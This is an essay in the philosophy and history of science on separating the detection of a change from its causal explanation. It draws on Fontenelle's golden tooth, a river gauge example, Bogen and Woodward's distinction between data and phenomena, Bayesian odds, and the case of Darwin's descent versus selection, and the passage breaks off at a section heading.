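# Showing that a change occurred and explaining what produced it

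## Two questions about any change: did it happen, and what produced it?

Showing that something has changed and explaining what produced the change require different evidence. Detection means showing that a change occurred, beyond what chance or faulty measurement could explain, without identifying its cause. Attribution means estimating how much each of several causes contributed to a detected change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that assesses climate research) makes the same distinction in its formal definitions. Doctors, geologists and biologists have also had to separate the two questions, sometimes after long disputes in which one side was arguing about whether a change had occurred and the other about why. The same dispute now occurs over artificial intelligence, where researchers can agree that a trend has steepened but disagree about why.

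### The golden tooth

The best-known warning against explaining a change before checking that it happened comes from Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle's *Histoire des oracles* (1687), a French attack on the belief that demons had spoken through the pagan oracles. Fontenelle tells of a seven-year-old boy in Silesia, a region now mostly in Poland, who lost his milk teeth in 1593 and grew a gold tooth in place of one of them. Jakob Horst, a professor of medicine at Helmstedt, wrote a history of the tooth in 1595, claiming that it was partly natural and partly miraculous, and that God had sent it to comfort the Christians in their troubles with the Turks. Rolandus wrote a book on it the same year, Ingolsteterus wrote against him, Rolandus replied, and Libavius collected all their views and added his own. Then a goldsmith examined the tooth and found a thin plate of gold skillfully fitted over an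 ordinary one.

Fontenelle drew a rule from this. In Aphra Behn's English version of 1688, *The History of Oracles and the Cheats of the Pagan Priests*, he asks his readers to be "assured of the Matter of Fact" before they look for the cause, and refuses to be "so ridiculous as to find out a Cause for what is not". He adds a smaller example. Learned physicians had explained why underground places are hot in winter and cool in summer, until better physicians discovered that they are not. (The temperature of a deep cellar hardly moves. A visitor coming in from the frost feels it as warm.)

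The events in Silesia differed a little from Fontenelle's account and are more instructive. Ruel-Kellermann (2020), in *Un exploit technique dans l'art dentaire au XVIe siècle*, quotes an account printed in 1594 in which Horst describes his own examination. He handled the tooth, watched the boy eat with it and made him rinse his mouth. He also rubbed it with a touchstone, a dark stone on which gold leaves a recognisable streak, and judged the metal slightly better than Rhine gold. Horst did check the tooth, then, but he took a correct result about its surface to apply to the whole tooth. In a version of the story that the anatomist Philippe Frédéric Blandin published in 1836, a goldsmith even analysed a piece cut from the tooth and found that it was real gold. The examiner grew suspicious only when he returned the next day and saw that the notch had vanished. He then worked a probe in at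 the gum and lifted off the plate.

Some of Horst's contemporaries had suspected fraud sooner. Duncan Liddel, a Scottish physician, had heard that the tooth was larger than the others and that its neighbour was missing, and he concluded that someone had tampered with it. Horst, meanwhile, explained in detail how the gold got there. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, his 145-page treatise argued that an unusual alignment of the planets when the boy was born in December 1585 had increased the heat of the sun, and that this heat had turned bone in his jaw to gold.

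### Four claims and a river gauge

Horst's treatise makes four claims in turn, each of which needed its own support. They are easier to tell apart in a simpler, invented case. A post with a painted scale stands in a river, just upstream of a weir (a low dam with gates). The water reaches the 140 cm mark on Monday and the 152 cm mark on Friday.

1. The data show a difference: the gauge reads 12 cm higher.
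2. The thing measured changed: the post has sunk 5 cm into the riverbed, so the river rose 7 cm.
3. A given factor caused the change: the keeper closed the weir, and without that the river would not have risen.
4. The cause worked through a given mechanism: with the gates shut, less water left that stretch of river than entered it, and the surplus collected behind the weir until it stood high enough to pour over the top as fast as the river delivered it.

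Data are the recorded readings, counts, specimens or scores from which people infer a change. Woodward (1989), a philosopher of science, describes them roughly as what a measuring or recording device registers in a form that people can perceive and inspect. In this example, they are two numbers in a notebook. A phenomenon is a stable feature of the world that people infer from data and try to explain with theories, such as a trend or a lasting rise in the water.

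The step from the notebook to the river can fail in two ways. One is chance: if wind and ripples make readings scatter by a centimetre, a difference of one centimetre means nothing, while a difference of twelve is safe. The other is an artefact, an apparent change that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. The sinking post accounts for 5 of the 12 centimetres. Written out,

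change in reading = rise of the water + sinking of the post,

which is one equation with two unknowns. The gauge alone cannot separate them. Nor would a thousand more readings from the same post, since averaging removes ripples and leaves the sinking exactly where it was. Someone has to make a different kind of measurement, for example by levelling the post against a mark cut in bedrock. An artefact can also hide a change. Had frost lifted the post by 7 cm while the river rose by 7, the notebook would have shown no difference at all.

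What counts as an artefact depends partly on the question. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a two-part definition by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. First, an artefact arises when a stray process interferes with the causal chain that should run from the object of study to the reading. Second, the proper chain depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Their example is the sparkle that kidney stones produce on a sonogram. It is an artefact to an anatomist, because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but a physician looking for stones wants to see it. Similarly, an engineer studying how posts settle in mud would keep the 5 cm and treat the river as the nuisance.

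Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and choosing it carelessly causes a good deal of trouble. "Why does the gauge read 12 cm higher?" and "Why is the river 7 cm higher?" are different questions, and the answer to the first has to mention mud. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that scientific theories explain facts like the rise of the river and usually not the individual readings. A phenomenon may also go unexplained for a long time. Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, therefore calls phenomena potential explananda, because scientists often encounter one while they are still looking for a theory that explains it.

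### From the change to its cause

A surveyor who has never heard of the weir can establish that the river rose 7 cm. Rain, a fallen tree downstream or a shut gate could each have raised it by that amount, and the surveyor can't distinguish between these possible causes from the levelling work.

Astronomers faced this kind of problem with the first planet they found around a sun-like star. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz measured how fast the star 51 Pegasi moves towards or away from the Earth, and found that this speed rose and fell regularly. A planet pulling on the star would produce this pattern, but Apel points out that a pulsation of the star, or spots on its surface turning in and out of view, could produce it too. The pattern was good evidence of a planet only once the astronomers had grounds for ruling out these other explanations.

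A cause, as the term is used here, is a factor whose absence or alteration would have changed the outcome. What would have happened in that case is called the counterfactual. Here it is the river's level on Friday with the gates open, which nobody can observe and which therefore has to be estimated. The keeper can open the gates again and see whether the water drops by 7 cm. A second gauge, far enough upstream to be unaffected by the weir, can stand in for the river without the weir. Or a hydraulic engineer can calculate the level from the flow. Each method rests on an assumption that a critic may dispute (that the weather held steady, that the two stretches of river respond alike, that the engineer's model is sound).

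A confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, can make the comparison misleading by creating an association between them. Suppose the keeper shuts the gates whenever heavy rain is on the way, to protect a town downstream. The rain also raises the water level by itself. A year of records would therefore show high water on days with shut gates, even if the gates leaked so badly that they held nothing back.

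Attribution proper begins when a change has more than one cause. Suppose rain did fall that week, and the gauge beyond the weir's reach rose by 2 cm. If rain raises both stretches equally, the rain caused about 2 of the 7 cm and the weir about 5. This is a stronger claim than "the weir raised the river", and it is easier to get wrong because an error in the total also makes the shares wrong. Someone who overlooked the sunken post would credit the weir with 10 cm, twice its true effect.

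### What a mechanism adds

If the controls of the weir were in a locked hut, with only a lever sticking out through the wall, the villagers could still learn over many trials that the river rises when they push the lever up and falls when they pull it down. They would then know a cause of the river's level about as securely as anyone can, but have no idea how the lever changes it.

A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and steps through which a cause produces its effect. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the most cited account. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the sending cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to the receiving cell, changing its electrical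 state. The cells and molecules are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. If the sequence is written A → B → C, the arrows represent the activities that explain the change, so a scientist who cannot say what activity an arrow stands for has a gap in the explanation at that point.

Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, and said they did not think every explanation describes a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, later philosophers have mostly avoided defining "mechanism" by strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and have instead offered descriptions that fit how scientists use the word.

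The villagers could also be right about the cause and wrong about the mechanism. Perhaps the gates leak and hold back hardly any water, but when shut they catch driftwood, and the driftwood dams the river. Shutting the gates still raised the level, because the wood would have floated through if they were open. The mechanism matters for predicting what happens next. If sound gates are holding back the water, the rise will stop when the water reaches the top of the weir. If driftwood is damming the river, the rise will be large after a storm and may vanish when someone clears the wood.

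Each explanatory claim presupposes that the change happened, so adding explanations to an account can never make it more probable than the bare claim of a change, though the detailed version is usually more satisfying to read. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the river rose, 80% sure that the weir caused the rise if there was one, and 70% sure that, if the weir did cause it, it did so because water collected behind the gates. They should be about 53% sure of the whole account (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70).

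### Three mistakes

Arguments about change go wrong in three ways often enough to deserve names.

One mistake is to deny a change because no mechanism is known. A surveyor's measurements can show that a river has risen even if a resident insists that it cannot have, since it has not rained. Their reliability depends on the quality of the survey, not on rain. Dan-Cohen encountered a similar dispute during fieldwork in a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton. According to WashU, two researchers had made something new out of biological parts without knowing exactly how, and part of their claim was that one did not need to know. A reviewer called the result an artefact. Not knowing how it worked was a fair reason to ask for more checks on the experiment, but did not by itself show that the result was an artefact.

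Still, the lack of a known mechanism is sometimes evidence that a change didn't happen. In 1595 nobody knew of any way for a jaw to grow gold, which was a good reason to want more proof than a streak on a touchstone. This kind of objection should count heavily when well-tested knowledge rules the change out, but only a little when someone just can't think how it would happen.

It is also a mistake to count evidence of the change as evidence for a favoured mechanism. Evidence favours explanation A over explanation B only to the extent that it was more likely under A than under B. Statisticians write this comparison as the ratio P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B). A rise of 7 cm is about as likely from a shut weir as from a tree across the channel further down, so the ratio is close to 1, and measuring the rise more precisely would not change that. The hour at which the rise began might favour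 the shut weir, if it matches the keeper's log. Similarly, the golden streak on Horst's touchstone could not favour planetary heat, a gift from God or a thin gold plate over the others, because all three would lead us to expect it.

The last mistake is the one Fontenelle criticized, explaining a change that was never established. When part of the change is real, the mistake is harder to notice than it was with the tooth. For example, an engineer who never learns that the post sank might adjust a model of the weir until it yields a rise of exactly 12 cm. The model is wrong because it fits the gauge perfectly, since 5 cm of the recorded rise came from the post sinking into the mud.

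## Can a change be established before it is explained?

Isaac Newton's law of gravity is the standard example of a scientific claim that people had good reason to accept long before anyone could explain it. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton argued that every body attracts every other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them, but he did not say how the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected because they thought bodies could move one another only by contact. Huygens called the idea of attraction absurd, and Leibniz said it would amount to a perpetual miracle. Newton answered in the General Scholium, a short essay added to the second edition in 1713. He wrote that he had not been able to find the cause of gravity from the phenomena and would feign no hypotheses (*hypotheses non fingo*). He considered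 it enough that gravity really existed and acted according to the laws he had set out.

Newton's evidence did not depend on knowing the cause of gravity. Part of it compared the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, and a stone at the surface is one radius away. If gravity weakens as the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the stone's rate. The Moon "falls" in the sense that its path bends away from a straight line. Because the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, the Moon should fall as far in a minute as the stone falls in a second, which is about 4.9 metres. Newton calculated the Moon's actual fall from its distance and the length of the month, and the result agreed with this prediction. A critic could have challenged the astronomical measurements or the geometry,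 but the lack of a mechanism was not a fault in either.

Newton would have liked a mechanism for gravity. In a 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, he called it a great absurdity that matter could act on distant matter with nothing in between. But he did not let that worry count against the agreement between the Moon's motion and a stone's fall.

### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward turned this kind of restraint into a general argument about science, against the common view among philosophers that theories predict and explain what people observe. They argued that nobody observes that lead melts at 327 degrees C, although Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher who held a similar view to the one they opposed, had listed this among the laws about observable things.

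People observe a series of thermometer readings. In one common method, a laboratory worker packs powdered metal into a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, heats the tube, and writes down the reading when a change of colour shows that the metal has begun to melt. The sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the metal, and the worker may notice the colour a moment late, so repeated trials give slightly different readings. If five trials give 327.3, 327.6, 327.4, 327.8 and 327.4 °C, the mean is 327.5 °C, which is not one of the recorded readings.

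Each reading x can be written as

x = T + e,

where T is the true melting point and e is the sum of many small disturbances in that trial. The mean of n readings is T plus the mean of the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to push the reading up as down, and if their effects simply add together, they mostly cancel. The usual measure of what remains is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the typical scatter of a single reading. Here s is 0.2 and n is 5, so the standard error is about 0.09, and the worker would report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many trials.

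Bogen and Woodward's argument has three steps, and all of them are visible in this example.

1. The readings are evidence for the melting point. The worker infers it from them and does not see it.
2. A theory of the structure of lead explains the melting point and not the readings. It might show why the crystal gives way near 327 °C, but not why the third reading was 327.4, which also depended on the purity of the sample, the sensor and the worker's attention.
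3. The inference from readings to melting point requires assumptions about the errors, but no theory of why lead melts where it does. Someone who had never heard of atoms could carry it out.

The melting point helps to cause each reading, which complicates the second step. Bogen and Woodward accept this and don't object to calling the melting point an explanation of the reading in a loose sense. But they mean a stricter kind of explanation, which shows in detail how a result depends on a few factors and covers many different cases. A full account of the third reading would describe only one tube on one afternoon, and a different thermometer would require a different account.

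The third step is the one that matters for claims about change, but averaging would not help if the sensor always read two degrees high. The worker can check for this by calibrating the apparatus on something whose value is already known, such as another metal. If the sensor reads two degrees high there too, the worker can correct for the error without knowing why it occurs.

### Trusting readings that nobody can explain

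Bogen and Woodward use cases from the history of science to argue that we can trust an instrument before we understand how it produces its readings. Before the physicist Ernst Abbe's work in 1873, scientists generally misunderstood how an ordinary microscope forms an image. But they could check what they saw by looking for the same structure with a different stain or no stain, or by disturbing the specimen and seeing whether the image changed as expected.

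An instrument can also fail such a check. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon give off protons when alpha particles (the nuclei of helium atoms) strike them. Both groups relied on people who counted faint flashes on a screen through a microscope. The Cambridge physicists tested the Vienna observers and found that they went on reporting flashes when the supposed source was completely shielded. That was enough to discredit the counts, even without a theory of human vision to explain the error.

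The most elaborate case is the discovery of weak neutral currents at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1973. When a neutrino, a particle with no electric charge, strikes an atomic nucleus, it usually turns into a muon, which leaves a long straight track in a detector. A new theory predicted that the neutrino would sometimes remain a neutrino and leave no track, so a photograph would show only a short spray of tracks from the struck nucleus. But neutrinos also knocked neutrons out of the surrounding equipment, and a stray neutron could produce the same picture.

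The physicists could not calculate how many neutrons to expect, because they had no adequate theory of the forces involved and did not fully know the properties of their beam. They used several rough simulations to set an upper limit. They also looked at where the sprays occurred. Neutrons should have struck mostly near the walls of the chamber, but the candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of it. Roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs seemed to show neutral currents. The physicists could make a good case that neutrons had not produced them all, but could not say which ones were genuine. A team at the National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago then found neutral currents with electronic detectors, which had quite different weaknesses.

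According to Woodward's *Data and Phenomena* (1989), one sign that a phenomenon is real is that it becomes easier to detect as measurement improves. In parapsychology, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy, the effects instead shrink as the controls get stricter. Defenders have complained that critics offer no unified explanation of the results, only a jumble of possible frauds, unconscious hints and flukes. Bogen and Woodward think the critics don't need one. If an experiment did not exclude fraud, hints and flukes, it did not establish a phenomenon, and critics can say so while admitting that they have no idea what produced the results.

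They also point out that scientists often revise their theories of fundamental causes, but these revisions rarely cast doubt on the phenomena. Einstein, for example, replaced Newton's account of gravity without casting any doubt on the path of the Moon. If a phenomenon were only as secure as the accepted account of the causes behind its data, each revision would endanger it.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton turned the same idea into practical advice in *Three Fragments from a Sociologist's Notebooks* (1987). He told researchers to establish the phenomenon first, that is, to make sure it exists and is regular enough to call for an explanation. He knew everyone would agree with this in the abstract, but thought it worth writing down because people, including scientists, so often explain things that are not so.

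### Three objections

Merton's advice is only useful if researchers can establish a phenomenon without relying on the theory they will later use to explain it. Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward’s data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, argues that they often do rely on it. In one of his two cases, the "zebra pattern" of magnetic stripes in the rock of the ocean floor, scientists could ignore data that looked irrelevant from their theoretical point of view. In the other, the neutral current experiment, he argues that the theory under test was critical in judging which data were reliable. This would be a serious problem, since data selected with the help of a theory are likely to support it.

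Philosophers call data "theory-laden" when people must assume some theory to collect or interpret them. All data are theory-laden to some degree. Even taking a patient's temperature involves assumptions about how thermometers respond to heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), many philosophers now ask why this should be a problem if the assumptions are correct. In *Data and phenomena* (2011), a later defence of the distinction between the two, Woodward accepts that theory has many roles in research, such as suggesting what to look for. He denies only that the inference from data to a phenomenon must rest on the theory that explains the phenomenon.

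Whether the reasoning is circular depends on which theory the researcher assumes. The theory of thermometers does not depend on why lead melts at 327 °C, so using a thermometer to measure the melting point is harmless. In the CERN experiment, the new theory gave physicists a reason to search for sprays without muons, which was also harmless. Their reasoning would have been circular if they had counted a doubtful photograph as genuine because the theory required it. The argument from the walls of the chamber protected against this because it depended on how neutrons travel, not on whether neutral currents exist. Schindler's cases are a good reason to check how scientists selected their data, but they don't show that the selection must depend on the theory under test.

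A more radical objection comes from McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*. He points out that one can split any set of data into a pattern and a remainder, and can do so in infinitely many ways:

data = pattern A + remainder A = pattern B + remainder B = …

The same weather records contain a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and slower movements over centuries, and whichever of these we pick, we can treat the rest as noise. Nothing in the data shows which pattern is the phenomenon. McAllister concludes that investigators decide this by choosing how much noise they will tolerate. He makes the same argument about measurements of lead's melting point. Bogen and Woodward take it for granted that the readings scatter around a level line, but the same readings would fit any number of wavy lines, on which the melting point varies with some unidentified factor.

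McAllister still holds this view as firmly nearly thirty years later. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), he argues that nobody has found a criterion to separate real patterns from spurious ones, and that if any pattern in data is real then all of them are. His best illustration is the height of the sea, which shows several patterns, each of them noise to someone studying another. The surface is about 20 km higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Tides, currents, winds and differences in water density all contribute to variations on that smaller scale.

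Woodward replies that scientists do not infer phenomena from the shape of the data alone. They also make assumptions about what produces the errors, and those assumptions can be true or false. If someone suspects that the melting point of lead varies with air pressure, they can melt more lead at a different pressure. A particular wavy line drawn before the new trials may miss the new readings badly, and the investigator cannot change that by deciding otherwise. This is so even though, as McAllister can point out, the larger set of readings will also contain infinitely many patterns.

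I think McAllister is right about the choice of question but wrong about the answer. The same gauge might show that a river has risen since Monday, fallen since last spring and stayed level over a century. "Has the river risen?" has no definite answer until the person asking gives a starting date and says how much ordinary variation to ignore, but the answer then depends on the river.

The third objection, from Glymour (2000) in *Data and phenomena*, is that the distinction is unnecessary. As Apel reports his argument, statisticians already distinguish between a sample, such as the lead someone melted, and a population, such as all lead. If a phenomenon is just a fact about the population, Bogen and Woodward have only renamed this distinction.

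This works well enough for an opinion poll but less well for the sunken post, where even a perfect sample of readings would give the wrong water level. Woodward had drawn a related distinction in 1989 between errors in data, such as misread dials and swapped digits, and errors about a phenomenon, which may come from failing to control some outside influence. A statistician could fairly answer that handling such influences is part of statistics too. If so, the disagreement is largely about words, though the separate names are still a useful reminder that a precise average may be an average of the wrong thing.

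Apel replies instead that some phenomena are not patterns in data. The planet orbiting 51 Pegasi is one, since astronomers inferred it from the pattern in the star's speed. This example also complicates the order of establishing and explaining. Astronomers established the star's motion, explained it by a planet, and then had a new phenomenon, the planet, for theories of planet formation to explain. Bogen (2009), in *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, argues that scientists regularly have to accept causal mechanisms that they detect from data but that no instrument registers directly. Merton's advice therefore applies at each step, and cannot mean that scientists must finish all their observing before they begin explaining.

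### How much should a missing mechanism count?

None of this means that a missing mechanism is irrelevant to whether a change occurred. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it a definite place. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | change) / P(evidence | no change).

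Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the change occurred than if it did not. Three people who start with different opinions about whether it occurred should end up as follows.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 to 7 | about 429 to 1 | about 99.8% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| One in a million | about 1 to 1,000,000 | about 1 to 1,000 | about 0.1% |

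The quality of the measurement determines the ratio, because the denominator, P(evidence | no change), is the chance of getting such readings through luck or an artefact. If there is a 1% chance that some hidden fault would produce the same readings, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however many decimal places the instrument shows. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore a demanding standard. The checks that Bogen and Woodward describe, such as calibrating the sensor or shielding the source, are ways to reduce the denominator.

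The lack of a known mechanism lowers the odds that a change happened, before we consider the evidence for it. If the change did not happen, the probability that nobody knows a mechanism for it is about 1. If it did happen, some mechanism exists, and there is some probability q that it escaped notice. We should therefore multiply the odds by about q.

In a young field, where most mechanisms are still undiscovered, q might be 0.9. Someone who would otherwise have given the change a 30% chance should lower that to about 28%. After the thousandfold evidence, they should be 99.7% sure. In a field that scientists have searched thoroughly, q might be 0.01. The same person should then lower the 30% to about 0.4%, but the evidence would still raise it to about 81%. The lack of a known mechanism is a stronger reason for doubt the more thoroughly people have looked for one, but good measurements can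 usually overcome it.

A change is harder to establish when a well-supported theory rules it out. The change can then have happened only if the theory is wrong about this case, so before the evidence is considered, the change can be no more probable than that failure. If that probability is one in a million, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the change happened than if it didn't raises it to only about 0.1%, and an undiscovered fault in the equipment is far more likely. Physicists reasoned this way in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The result was very unlikely to be due to statistical chance, but it contradicted relativity, which a century of experiments supported, and most physicists expected a mistake. The team later found a badly connected optical cable in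 its timing system.

Enough evidence can still establish a change that seemed very unlikely at first. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the one-in-a-million case from 0.1% to about 50%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. These figures hold only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Three laboratories that all take their time from the same faulty clock, for example, provide only one piece of evidence between them.

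People who object to a reported change do not always say whether they mean that nobody can see how it could happen or that it is impossible, and it is easy to slide from the first claim to the second. A critic who means the second should be able to name the theory that rules out the change and say what evidence supports it. The theory may rule out only one explanation of the change. For example, showing that one proposed force is too weak to move a continent does not show that no force could move it.

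### When a story replaces evidence

Knowing of a mechanism can justify greater confidence that a change occurred. Suppose it raises a person's estimate of the probability of a change from 1% to 30% before they see the measurements. Measurements that would have brought them to 91% without the mechanism will now bring them to 99.8%. This is reasonable when the mechanism has independent support, as when engineers have already seen weirs raise the water in other rivers. It is a mistake when someone has invented the mechanism to fit the readings, because the readings then count twice, once as evidence for the change and once as the source of the mechanism that makes the change seem likely.

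The double counting is hard to notice because plausible explanations are so easy to produce. Paul Lazarsfeld, Merton's colleague at Columbia University, demonstrated this in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of American troops in the Second World War. He listed several findings with a short explanation of each. For instance, he wrote that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from the cities because they were more used to hardship. Once readers had had time to find the list obvious, he told them that every finding on it was the opposite of what the study had found. The true results would have seemed obvious too. If the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, having an explanation should not change anyone's confidence in either result.

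Scientists made a similar mistake with N-rays. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint spark, and several of his colleagues saw the effect too. Bogen and Woodward, drawing on a study by Irving Klotz, attribute this partly to French national feeling and partly to the recent discovery of other new radiations, such as X-rays, which predisposed people to accept one more. It was reasonable to expect a new kind of ray in 1903, but the observations were unreliable. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that was essential to the experiment. The observers kept reporting the same effects. They were about as likely to see the brightening without the rays as with them, which makes the ratio in Bayes' rule close to 1, so even a hundred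 such sightings should have left everyone about as confident in N-rays as before.

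## Traces of the past: how descent was accepted before natural selection

Charles Darwin made two claims in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The first was that living species descend, with modification, from earlier, different species, and originally from one or a few forms. The second was that natural selection was the main cause of the modification. Individuals vary, some variations help them survive and breed, and offspring tend to inherit those variations, so the helpful ones spread over many generations. For about seventy years, many biologists accepted the first claim, that a change had occurred, but doubted the second, about what produced it.

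Darwin himself treated descent and natural selection as separate claims. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that he had had "two distinct objects in view": to show that species had not been created separately, and to show that natural selection had been the chief agent of change. He thought he had probably exaggerated the power of selection, but hoped he had at least helped to overthrow the belief in separate creations. Gayon, in *History of Evolution Theories*, quotes an 1863 letter in which Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray that he personally cared a great deal about natural selection, but that it seemed "utterly unimportant" compared with the question of whether species had been created or modified.

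### What each claim rested on

Nobody in 1859 had watched one species turn into another, so Darwin had to infer descent from the traces it had left. One trace was that living things fall into groups within groups. A tiger is a cat, a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate. Descent would produce this pattern, because when a lineage splits, both branches keep most of their ancestor's traits and then add changes of their own. Machines don't fall into a single arrangement like this. A manufacturer can put the same engine in a boat and a lorry, so sorting by engine gives different groups from sorting by purpose.

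Geography supplied another trace. The birds and plants of the Galápagos Islands strongly reminded Darwin of mainland South America. Australia is an even clearer case. In *Evolution as Fact and Theory* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asks why all its large native mammals are marsupials (mammals such as kangaroos, most of which carry their young in a pouch). The pattern makes sense if they descend from ancestors that were isolated there. Being best suited to the place does not explain it, since mammals that people brought from other continents have wiped out many marsupials.

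In South America, Darwin also found fossils of extinct animals related to the armadillos and sloths that still live there. Palaeontologists later found some of the intermediate forms between larger groups. A reptile's lower jaw contains several bones, while a mammal's contains only one. According to Gould, the extra bones shrank step by step in the ancestors of mammals, and two of them became the hammer and anvil of the ear. Fossils from two lineages have both the old jaw joint and the new one.

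Finally, some organs had no apparent use. Some beetles, for example, have small wings sealed under fused wing-cases. A designer would have no obvious reason to make such wings, but a beetle could have inherited them from an ancestor that flew.

The case for selection was different. Breeders had shown that domestic animals vary, that they pass on their differences, and that choosing which ones breed can change a stock considerably, as it had with pigeons. Darwin took the idea of a struggle for existence from the economist Thomas Malthus. If each pair of animals left four young that survived to breed, their numbers would double every generation and grow a million-fold in twenty. No population can do this for long, so most young must die or fail to breed. If the survivors differ from the rest in ways they can pass on, the population will change.

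This argument shows that some selection must occur, but not how much of the history of life it explains. Gayon points out that Darwin had no direct evidence of natural selection in the wild. The traces of descent could not make up for this lack of evidence. The historian Jonathan Hodge raised this problem in an exchange with the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) on *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*. He asked whether the facts about fossils, geography and anatomy would have fitted just as well if something else had gradually adapted the descendants of a common ancestor to different ways of life. One candidate was the inheritance of acquired characters, in which parents pass on changes they gained through use or habit. In the last section's terms, the ratio between the two explanations was close to 1.

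Sober replied that he knew of one place where Darwin did separate them. Worker ants are sterile but have bodies suited to their work. Habit cannot explain these features, because workers have no offspring to inherit what they acquire. Selection can, if the fertile relatives of useful workers leave more descendants.

### True causes

Darwin opened the *Origin* with breeding and selection, and left most of the evidence from fossils, geography and classification until later. This order is strange if the evidence for descent was stronger than the evidence for selection. He may have chosen it partly because of a rule he knew from the astronomer John Herschel and the geologist Charles Lyell, the two readers he most wanted to impress.

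The rule goes back to Newton, who wrote that we should admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain what we see. Later writers called a cause with independent evidence for its existence a *vera causa*, or true cause. Hodge (1977), in *The Structure and Strategy of Darwin's 'Long Argument'*, explains the rule with a dead rabbit in a garden. The neighbour's cat is a reasonable suspect because we already know that cats exist and can kill rabbits. The neighbour's hamster exists but could not have killed the rabbit. A burst of radiation might have been deadly enough, but if someone proposes it only to explain the death, we have no independent evidence that it exists. Hodge therefore distinguishes three questions: whether a cause exists, whether it is able to produce the effect, and whether it did so in this case. Knowing that the cat exists and can kill rabbits answers only the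 first two.

Herschel applied the rule to the cooling of the Earth's climate. The Earth's orbit was slowly becoming more circular, which would slightly reduce the heat the planet received from the Sun. Herschel called this a true cause, but wrote that whether it was large enough was "another consideration". Pence argues in *Sir John F. W. Herschel and Charles Darwin* that Hodge has misread how Herschel used the rule. On Pence's reading, calling something a true cause only made it worth investigating, and the test came afterwards.

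William Whewell, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, disagreed with Herschel. He thought that a rule restricting scientists to familiar causes would stop them from discovering unfamiliar ones. He put more weight on what he called the consilience of inductions, in which one hypothesis explains several quite different classes of facts. Historians still disagree about whether Herschel or Whewell mattered more to Darwin. Thagard, in *Darwin and Whewell*, argues that Whewell influenced Darwin on both consilience and true causes.

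Each standard gave Darwin a reason to put both claims in one book. Herschel's required a known process that could modify species, and earlier believers in the change of species had not convincingly supplied one. Whewell's required the theory to connect a wide range of facts, and the best of these were traces of descent. Darwin also gave his own reason in the introduction to the *Origin*. He wrote that a naturalist might well conclude from such traces that species had descended from other species, but that this conclusion "would be unsatisfactory" until someone showed how species had become so well adapted.

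Bradley (2022), in *Natural selection according to Darwin*, doubts that the *Origin* was meant to prove that selection was a true cause. Darwin never called selection a true cause in print, though he used the phrase three times in the book, once for "community of descent". In 1860 he complained to his friend Joseph Hooker that the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley attached too much importance to proving that selection was a true cause. However, in an 1863 letter to the botanist George Bentham, Darwin did include among the grounds for believing in selection that it was a true cause (*vera causa*), though he wrote that the belief rested "chiefly" on the many facts it connected.

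Darwin also found a precedent in Newton's quarrel with Leibniz over gravity. He read about it in a biography of Newton in February 1860, and was pleased by Newton's reply that one can understand how a clock moves without knowing why its weight falls. He added the comparison with gravity to the third edition of the *Origin* in 1861. The parallel isn't exact, because Darwin's critics asked whether selection was strong enough to have made new species, a question about the evidence for selection itself. Newton's critics accepted that bodies fall and planets orbit, and asked what caused the attraction.

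### Seventy years of doubt

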